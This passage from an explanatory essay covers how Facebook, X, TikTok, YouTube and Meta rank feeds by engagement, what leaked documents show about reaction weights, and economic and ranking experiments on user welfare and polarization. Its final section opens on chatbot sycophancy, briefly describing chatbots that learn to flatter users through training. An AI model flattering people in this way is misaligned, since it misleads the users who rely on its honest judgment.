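Publishers also complained. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that autumn about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying." It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people who objected to it or were arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's pieces on self-care and animals struggled to find readers. Facebook's formula counted such arguments as meaningful interactions. Peretti had a stake in the matter because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint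 when they warned in a memo of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same thing. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and politicians may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own negativity. Their accounts are better evidence of what people thought the feed rewarded than of how much it changed politics, which later experiments address more directly.

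Facebook's staff proposed repairs to protect users. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI," raised a post's score if the system expected the post to collect comments and shares as people passed it on. In early tests, reducing this boost for posts about civic matters and health lowered the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier, partly to protect users' well-being.

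In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. User surveys and criticism of Facebook's role before the January 6 riot at the US Capitol had contributed to the change. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the disadvantages of using engagement measures for sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades.

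### The angry reaction

The best-known weight in the documents is the one for the "angry" emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* for The Washington Post, report that in 2017 Facebook began counting it and the other new reactions as five likes each. Choosing a reaction takes slightly more effort than tapping "like," so the company took it as a sign of stronger feeling. Facebook also tended to give high weights to features it wanted people to adopt, such as live video, which at one time had a weight of up to 600.

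Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objects that the Post's headline singles out anger when "love" and "sad" earned the same five points, but this objection does not rebut the 2019 finding.

Facebook cut the weight on all reactions from five to four in 2018. Staff proposed a lower weight for "angry" in 2019, but the company rejected this at the last minute. In 2020 it cut the weight on every reaction to 1.5, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

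Facebook kept this fault for about three years, even though removing it did not measurably reduce use, so lost revenue can't be the whole explanation. One employee wrote that the company had chosen caution in 2019 because it did not want to treat different emotions differently. Others had pointed out that anger is a normal human emotion and might matter to protest movements. The relatively small number of angry reactions may explain why removing the fault had so little effect on use. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions came to only about 3 percent of the points from likes.

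The repair may also have missed a larger problem. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this favored posts designed to provoke comments, like the parking post, which ranks first even with no credit for anger. This is hard to check because the available documents mostly end soon afterward.

Another safeguard failed because scores had no upper limit. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But an ordinary post scored a few hundred, while a few posts scored as much as a billion and would still rank above ordinary posts after their scores were halved.

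### What an A/B test can detect

Before a company adopts a proposed repair to its feed, it runs an A/B test, which often compares how many people open the app each day with and without the change. This is a good way to find out whether the change caused a difference, but the company has to choose which differences to look for and how long to wait for them.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), describes the clearest documented case. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world," and found that posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict these answers and moved the bad posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content, but the team wrote that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," meaning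 that people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts by a smaller amount. Facebook approved this second version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce use.

A spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that Facebook never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Roose and colleagues' sources did say that some proposals were dropped for other reasons. They said policy executives blocked a tool that would have told users when they had interacted with false news, fearing that it would mostly affect people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that account and said the tool had been less effective than hoped. After the 2020 election, Facebook also gave more prominence to reliable news publishers for a time. Employees asked to keep this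 "nicer news feed," but Rosen said the company had always meant it to be temporary.

Narayanan sorts the reasons someone might quit an app by whether a test could detect them. If the recommendations are dull, or leave people feeling bad after two hours, fewer people will open the app the next day, and an ordinary test will detect that. If someone quits after six months because they decide the app has done nothing for them, the company will have made many changes in the meantime and won't know which one was responsible. It can run six-month tests on a few important decisions, but not on every change.

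The last reason is the externality problem again. Some of the harm falls on people other than the user, and a longer test doesn't help detect it. Suppose a company shows half of a country's users less election misinformation. If the other half's feeds damage the election, both groups live with the result, so a comparison between them will show no difference.

Short tests can even hurt the company. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog by the company's data scientists, describes a test in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. Use fell at first. The analysts suspected that happier users would come back, so they ran the test for a year, and by the end the people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more. After a two-week test, the company would have rejected a change that was good for both it and its users. Instagram has reported a similar result after a shorter wait.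 Meta (2022) describes a model that sends notifications only when they are likely to change what the user does. It sent far fewer than a model based on predicted clicks, with no loss of engagement.

These cases are compatible with the optimistic view. If a fault gradually drives users away, a patient company can discover this and profit from fixing it. Facebook has not always chosen short-term revenue. In February 2018 a researcher there switched off almost all News Feed ranking for 0.05 percent of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that their experience got worse and that Facebook earned more from them. The company kept ranking the feed, presumably because it expected an annoying product to lose users eventually.

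### What the platforms disclosed in 2025 and 2026

X, formerly Twitter, has published the most detail. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that in January 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to release the feed's code and update it every four weeks. The ranking model uses the same kind of neural network as a chatbot, with a design adapted from Grok-1. Wiedemann's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* warned that the release was less transparent than it seemed, because a trained model now controlled the selection, whereas older code had openly included measurements for Musk's own posts and each US party's posts. X added the working weights on August 13, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

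JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through, shows that X still ranks posts by weighted probabilities. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each and sends 35 posts to the user. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of users who have taken it. People who calculated that one report cancels 468 likes misread the weights. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect. If a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 percent chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and copying the link adds only 0.02.

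X seems to have reduced its emphasis on replies. In the 2023 code, a reply had 54 times the weight of a like, based on figures in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a New York University analysis. In the 2026 code, the ratio is 10, or 40 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. The comparison is rough because the company has replaced the model that makes the predictions. The score still consists of predicted actions and viewing time.

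TikTok's ranking is less well documented. Narayanan's 2023 essay describes a mix of likes, comments and play time, in which watching a video to the end is a strong signal. When Instagram copied TikTok in 2022 by showing more posts from strangers, users protested so strongly that it reversed some of the changes. Users could easily see that their friends' posts had disappeared, so this fault was easier to complain about than a gradual loss of sleep.

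YouTube ranks videos anew each time a viewer opens the app, using watch history, the time of day and the device, according to a YouTube director named Beaupré, whose account appears in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. Watch time is still one measure of success. PPC Land's *YouTube's home feed quietly kills long-form video discovery* quotes a statement crediting recommendations with "robust watch time growth" in the areas where YouTube most wants to make money, including short videos and television screens.

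Meta, Facebook's parent company, has gone furthest in describing an alternative to engagement signals. In October 2025 it promised that recommendations for Reels, Facebook's short videos, would adapt faster to users' interests, partly through a "Not Interested" button, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). Three months later, Meta conceded in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that models trained only on likes, shares and watch time tend to recommend videos with high short-term value that miss people's true interests.

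Meta's engineers showed random users a one-question survey after a video, asking how well it matched their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the videos that the old system's rules identified as matching a user's interests, users said only 48.3 percent did. The engineers trained a small model to predict the survey answers, which raised that figure to 63.2 percent. They then added its prediction to the ranking formula, which now gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and moves those with a low one down.

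In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and retention, the share of users who come back, also improved. Using people's survey answers made the feed better by their own account, and Meta had a strong commercial reason to adopt the change. The test doesn't show what Meta would have done if ratings had risen but retention had fallen, as sessions did in the "bad for the world" experiment. The survey question is also narrow, since a person could be interested in every video they watched at two in the morning, rate each one five out of five, and still wish they had gone to bed.

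## Whether people want the time they spend: experiments from 2018 to 2025

A company that ranks its feed by engagement can defend itself by citing *revealed preference*, the economic idea that people's choices show what they want. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it is a counterexample. Since 2018, economists have tried to find out how common such people are by paying thousands of people to use social media less, or by offering them ways to limit their use.

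### Why engagement data cannot settle the question

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The outcome depends on four numbers:

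- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness."
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.

On average, a session then lasts for

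1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

items, and leaves the user better off by

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wants. The second covers the items the user watches after that, which bring no benefit and each use up time worth *W*.

Suppose a video is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1. The user wants five videos on average when *q* is 0.8. The table shows what happens when the company changes the feed.

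| Feed | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (*q* = 0.875) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish (*p* = 0.75) | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish (*p* = 5/6) | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise the average session from five videos to eight, so an A/B test that compares average session length would score them equally, even though one makes the user better off and the other worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy. Even that platform can't tell the two feeds apart, because it observes how long people stay but not what they get out of it.

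The fourth feed shows how far the threat of leaving protects users. Engagement climbs to ten videos, but if *p* goes any higher, a visit leaves the user worse off than staying away, so the reflective self stops opening the app and engagement drops to zero. Users leave only once the platform has used up the entire benefit of visiting, and a company that maximizes session length in this model will stop exactly at that point. Users who underestimate how long they will scroll will keep visiting even past that point.

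Engagement and welfare move together under some conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly as good for users as maximizing their welfare if no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value. If the more moreish items are also more valuable, both measures can rise together for a while before they diverge. They can also diverge when users aren't impulsive, as when someone sits through a long series of instructional videos because the platform didn't offer the short one that would have been enough.

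A company could learn which case it is in by asking people how long they had meant to stay, or by suggesting a break and counting how many leave immediately.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, a value judgment that someone who enjoys an unplanned hour of videos might object to. It also doesn't measure how moreish actual feeds are.

### Four weeks without Facebook

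For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They recruited 2,743 users and asked each how much money they would want for doing this. About 61 percent would do it for less than $102, and the researchers paid a random subset of this group to deactivate.

People who left gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile.

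The improvement is small, and participants rated their own well-being knowing they had quit Facebook, so some may have felt better because they expected to. The experiment also left out people who asked for $102 or more, who presumably had the most to lose. The result is therefore poor evidence that Facebook makes people miserable, but a defender of engagement still has to explain why participants did not feel worse after giving up an hour a day of something they had freely chosen.

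After the four weeks, the people who had left Facebook used it much less than the others did. They also valued it less, which led Allcott and colleagues to suggest that standard measures may exaggerate how much users benefit. Perhaps they had learned that they missed Facebook less than they expected, or perhaps the habit had weakened. In either case, leaving looks hardest to people who have not tried it. A platform can keep many users who would be content to stay away after a month without it, because few of them will ever go that long.

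### Separating habit from lack of self-control

Neither a habit nor an hour of television proves that people use Facebook against their own wishes. In the theory of rational addiction, people form habits knowingly. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a second experiment, which used two treatments to separate habit from failures of self-control.

Researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and installed an app that recorded screen time. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent 153 minutes a day.

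A random quarter of the participants was offered a bonus for cutting back. It paid $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150, or about $2.50 per hour given up. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day while the bonus lasted. If people have no habit, their use should return to normal as soon as the money stops. But it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that.

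The second treatment tested self-control. A random 60 percent of participants, chosen independently of the bonus, could set daily time limits for each app on their phone. Changes took effect only the next day, and most people who reached a limit had to wait for extra time or could not get any. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78 percent set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end of the experiment. Someone who already used the apps as much as they had planned would gain nothing from doing this. Access to the feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

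Gruber and Köszegi treated this demand for restraint as a sign of present bias, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that users want every hour they spend on an app. The complaint that social media research relies on self-reports mostly doesn't apply here, because the app recorded both the limits and the minutes.

Allcott and colleagues then combined the two treatments to estimate how much use results from self-control problems in the long run. They needed two numbers. One is ρ, the share of a habit that survives from one three-week period to the next. The other is λ, the extra use caused by each minute of accumulated habit. The effects of the bonus, in minutes per day, give two equations:

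19 = λρ × 56

12 = λ(ρ × 19 + ρ² × 56)

The solution is a ρ of about 0.3 and a λ of about 1.15. With these values, each minute of daily use that people give up eventually takes about half a minute more with it, because the habit shrinks. That half minute takes another quarter of a minute, and so on, and the total comes to nearly double the original cut. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, so the long-run reduction would be

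24.3 / (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) ≈ 48 minutes

This is 31 percent of the 153 minutes that people spent at the start.

The 31 percent is a projection, and one result counts against it. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, to 19 minutes a day in the last week, when it should have grown if habits amplify it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. The measured 16 percent is therefore the safer estimate. But the 31 percent could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although many users could override them, and most of the alternative assumptions gave higher estimates.

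Other features of the study make its results hard to generalize. It took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, with volunteers recruited through an advertisement, and participants set their limits with guidance from the surveys. About half of the time people saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone. The experiment also measured the attraction of whole apps, including web browsers, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from ranking, which other experiments test by reordering feeds.

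Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would still affect them after it ended, but they barely prepared for it. They learned of the bonus three weeks in advance. A forward-looking person would have started cutting back then to make the paid weeks easier, but participants reduced their use by only 12 percent of the amount the rational theory predicts. The control group also underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though each survey reminded people how much they had been using the apps. That error is only 4 percent, so most people who scroll more than they would like are not badly mistaken about how much they scroll.

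Forty-two percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Most thought their phones made their lives better, while 19 percent thought they made their lives worse. The treatments helped people concentrate but had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

The harm to a typical user may be too small to make them leave, even when the total harm is large. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of temptation at roughly 22 cents per person per day. Few people would close an account that connects them to their friends to save 22 cents a day. Across 240 million American social media users, however, that comes to about $19 billion a year, compared with Facebook's worldwide profit of $29 billion in 2020. The estimate is rough because it ignores how the effects build up over time.

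People who want to keep an app and use it less could instead buy a tool from another company, but only 5 percent of the people surveyed at the start were using one. Allcott and colleagues don't know why demand was so low when their own limits were so popular. Existing tools may be too easy to evade, or people may not have heard of them. Phone makers also control what other companies can offer. The study used only Android phones because Apple's system did not allow outside apps to impose such limits.

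For the platforms, meanwhile, a complete cure would remove somewhere between a sixth and a third of the use that they sell to advertisers.

### What people would pay for everyone to quit

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, describe another obstacle to leaving, one that would remain even if everyone had perfect self-control. A student who quits Instagram alone may miss the jokes classmates share and the parties they arrange there. The student might prefer that nobody used Instagram, but may still be better off using it while everybody else does.

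They tested this with more than 1,000 US college students, asking about TikTok and Instagram. First, they asked how much money a student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Next, they asked the same question but told students that all the other participants at their university would receive an offer to deactivate too. Last, they asked what students would pay, or need to receive, for all participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate.

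To encourage honest answers, the experimenters said they would draw an amount at random and make the offer only to students whose answers implied that they would accept. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for four weeks:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User quits alone | User wants $55 | User wants $47 |
| Other participants also receive an offer to quit | User wants $39 | User wants $37 |
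| All participants quit together | User would pay $24 | User would pay $6 |
| All quit together, with nonusers' answers included | Student would pay $43 | Student would pay $9 |

The first row is the best evidence for defenders of engagement. About 90 percent of users put a positive value on access, and $55 is a lot for four weeks of a free product. But these figures measure the value of access when everyone else stays on the app, so by themselves they don't show that TikTok greatly benefits its users. When students could remove the app for the whole group, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users preferred to do so.

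Instagram is the weaker case, since slightly more than half of its users did not want it gone and the average payment was only $6. Most students who used neither app would pay something to be rid of them (83 percent for TikTok and 56 percent for Instagram), so the apps impose an externality on nonusers.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked people who wished for a shared deactivation why they kept using the apps. The most common answer was fear of missing out, the main reason for 76 percent of these users on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. As a check, they also asked students about a maps app, which has no social features. Only 5 percent would rather live in a world without it, compared with 57 percent for TikTok and 58 percent for Instagram.

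Only 33 percent of TikTok's users said they would prefer a world without it, but 60 percent put a negative value on having it on campus for the next four weeks. Someone might like a shared month off without wanting to lose the app forever. The campus-wide shutdown would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two thirds of a university's students, so this choice may have felt less real than the offer to quit alone. College students also live unusually close to the people they follow, which probably makes missing out worse for them than for older users.

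If the result is even roughly right, a platform's user numbers are a poor guide to whether people are glad it exists. A student who would pay $24 to see TikTok disappear from campus would still have to be paid $55 to quit while classmates stayed, and the company counts that student as a loyal user. Each student who joins makes staying off the platform worse for the others, so it can grow by making life worse for people who don't use it. A competitor with a better feed doesn't solve the problem, because the first students to switch would leave their classmates behind, and no student can make everyone switch together by closing one account.

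## What changing the ranking does: experiments from 2020 to 2026

A student who would pay to see TikTok disappear from campus may dislike the whole app, or only the way it chooses videos. Experiments in which people quit an app can't separate the two, because quitting removes both the app and its ranking. Other researchers have kept people on the same platform and changed which posts they see first. These experiments also give some idea of how much usage a company would lose if it ranked posts by something other than engagement.

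### Switching the ranking off

The simplest alternative to a ranked feed is a chronological one, with the newest posts first. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users such a feed around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months the researchers could not detect any change in their political attitudes or in *affective polarization*, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for supporters of the other.

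A 2023 summary by the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics reports that people with the chronological feed saw less uncivil language on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Facebook's usual ranking seems to have reduced how much untrustworthy content people saw.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three other large experiments on Meta's platforms. One cut down on reshares, one showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and one removed political ads. None of them reduced polarization either, which is some evidence against the view that ranking causes political hatred.

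Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The "nicer news feed" that Facebook's employees asked to keep dates from the same weeks. People in the comparison group were therefore seeing less misinformation than usual, which made Facebook's ranking look better than it normally was. This is a good reason to doubt the finding about untrustworthy content, but it doesn't show that the usual ranking would have changed anyone's attitudes.

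Switching the ranking off may also fail to undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 American users of X. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for seven weeks, so some switched the algorithm on and others off.

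People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right on policy priorities, on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. People who switched it off did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, particularly conservative activists, and they kept following them afterward. Even the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

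The two groups might have differed to begin with, since choosing the chronological feed took some effort. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the contrast, but the groups may still have differed in personality. As in the Meta studies, neither switch affected polarization or well-being. So the evidence that ranking can shift political opinions is fairly good, at least for X in 2023, but turning ranking off has not been shown to reduce polarization. Conservatives may not consider the shift in opinions harmful, but users had not asked for it, and people are unlikely to complain about a change in their opinions if they don't trace it to the feed.

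### Whether people like what ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, had 806 Twitter users rate individual tweets. In February 2023 the researchers collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked timeline and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Users rated all the tweets in a random order, so they couldn't easily tell which timeline a tweet had come from.

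The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political party (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that party. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

Readers felt slightly happier after the ranked tweets, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The one prediction of the researchers that failed was therefore the one closest to the argument that markets correct such faults. They had expected the ranked timeline to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and people should return to a feed that makes them feel good.

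People were asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. They rated engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than unranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated ranked political tweets, the kind that most worry critics of engagement ranking, 0.18 standard deviations lower than unranked political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one and made readers happier, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. A Democrat would see fewer insults aimed at Democrats and about as many aimed at Republicans. Ranking by stated preference is therefore better for readers but may not help the people they already dislike.

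Using hostility only to break ties may avoid this problem. When two tweets had the same rating, the researchers preferred the one without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could search a far larger supply for civil posts from the other party.

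A later, longer experiment tested different feeds on Bluesky, a smaller social network. According to the Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for social media*, the psychologist William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats and gave each one of three custom feeds for two months around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, another was chronological, and the third limited the influence of the most extreme users.

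Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that after the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3 percent more political posts than those with the chronological feed. The third feed showed less toxic and moralizing content than the engagement feed, although nobody had programmed it to judge what posts said. Northwestern University (2026) says this did not hurt people's overall experience. The researchers wrote the engagement algorithm themselves, so the experiment tests the general method, not any large company's feed. It still suggests that users would accept a less toxic feed.

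Ranking can affect factual beliefs too. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people, in which simple changes to how posts were sampled and ranked altered what participants came to believe. Because the setting was controlled, the experiment can't establish how much this happens on TikTok.

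### Moving hostile posts down

A chronological feed removes all the effects of ranking, good and bad. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the ranking of only one kind of post. They worked without X's help, using a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it reached the user's screen. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

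In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment, which consisted of three days of normal use and a week of changed feeds. In one group, the extension moved the flagged posts far down the feed, so people saw 91 percent fewer of them. This group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In another group, the extension added flagged posts, and people ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change in feeling to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization.

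In surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were also about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, although this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Across all the groups, including people whose feeds stayed the same, 74 percent said the extension had not affected their experience of X. Others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Few people will complain about a fault that raises their anger by a few points without their noticing.

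Stray and colleagues carried out a much larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used an extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users. Their sample had 9,386 people, some of whom kept the platforms' own ranking. The others got one of five alternatives:

- The first moved up posts with "bridging" qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
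- The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, a liberal took a typically conservative position.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- "Add News" inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

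On average, the five changes reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people became cooler toward their own party. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

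This is a very small effect. It might be larger if a platform adopted the change for everyone, since the extension didn't work on phones and gave politicians and journalists no reason to post differently. It might also be partly due to chance, because the researchers tested ten outcomes and only three showed clear effects. But the effect is in the same direction as in the X experiment, and the changes in feeling are of similar size. There is now reasonable evidence that hostile posts make people slightly more hostile, and that ranking can reduce this.

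The least expected result was that users' own experience got slightly worse, mainly with "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes". "Add News" also produced one of the two clearest reductions in polarization, so the same posts made people a little less hostile to their opponents and made their feeds less pleasant. In economic terms, the reduced hostility is an externality, and a company that considered only user satisfaction would take the news out again. The version that ranked bridging posts higher and outrage lower reduced polarization without a clear loss in user experience.

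### What a platform gives up

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, changing the ranking reduced use only slightly, by 22 seconds per person per day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit. Across a million Facebook users, that adds up to around 6,000 hours a day, which managers would notice but which isn't a threat to the business.

On X, people spent 19 seconds more per day. If that is right, X could have had both a less divisive feed and more use. Stray and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't assume every platform has already found the best available trade-off between its own interests and society's. However, their extension recorded only desktop use, so some of the extra time may have shifted from people's phones.

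The shorter experiment on X suggests the opposite. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on use in the 2024 version of their paper, but accounts of the version published in *Science* in 2025 report a drop. According to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, although they engaged with a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes the drop in engagement as slight. The two experiments moved different posts and ran for different lengths of time, so the effect on X's business could plausibly be a small loss or a small gain.

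A platform loses more by abandoning ranking altogether. Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently use a platform for longer, and return to it more in the long run, than people with chronological feeds. This is a problem for critics who expect engagement ranking to drive users away eventually, since it retains them better than no ranking does.

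But a company can choose something between the two, and some of those choices may benefit it only after a long wait. Platform practitioners argue in Lawfare that companies that want to last have to think about more than engagement, including whether people have enjoyable connections on the platform. Facebook's year-long test of sending fewer notifications is the best published example of a delayed benefit. *Analytics at Meta* reports that satisfaction and use both eventually rose, and attributes this to people opening the app of their own accord once it interrupted them less.

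A short test would have missed this because the two effects work at different speeds. When Facebook doesn't send a notification, it loses a visit the same day, while people take months to change how often they open an app unprompted. Suppose a user opens the app ten times a day, four of them because of notifications. The company then cuts notifications so that they prompt only one visit a day, and daily unprompted visits rise steadily by one every 13 weeks.

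| Time since the cut | Prompted visits per day | Unprompted visits per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 weeks | 1 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 39 weeks | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 52 weeks | 1 | 10 | 11 |

After two weeks, use is down 28 percent, and almost any product team would stop the test. (The numbers are invented because Facebook's post describes the recovery only as gradual.) The company has to accept nine months of losses before it breaks even, and it can't know in advance that use will recover. A team that runs many two-week tests and keeps the winners will tend to collect changes that increase use quickly, even if nobody on the team wants to annoy users.

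It is harder to say how often such patience benefits a company. Companies have more reason to publish a year-long test that ended well than one that ended with fewer users. Notifications are also an unusually easy case, because people know when a phone interrupts them and can feel the relief when it stops, whereas an extra angry post in a feed is much less obvious.

TechYes' *Getting people to share more with their friends isn't always worthwhile* describes a less encouraging result from a 2021 Facebook presentation, which was part of the evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Meta. In the experiment, people shared more original posts, but they spent less time on the app and opened it less often, and the score for "meaningful social interactions" fell. One explanation offered at the trial was that people who have seen all their friends' posts may leave and not come back, so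 Facebook can't show them as many ads. The extra sharing doesn't prove that users were better off. But if they were, because they had caught up with their friends and put the phone away, all three measures would still have counted against the change.

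## How chatbots learn to flatter: findings from 2022 to 2026

Engineers at a social media company can look up how many points a comment adds to a post's score and change the number. A chatbot has no such list, because its habits come from several stages of training, and researchers disagree about which stage teaches it to flatter. The answer affects what a repair would cost. A company may lose customers by removing the flattery if chatbots flatter because people prefer agreement, but it may be able to fix the problem cheaply if the cause is a poor choice of training material.

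### The stages of training

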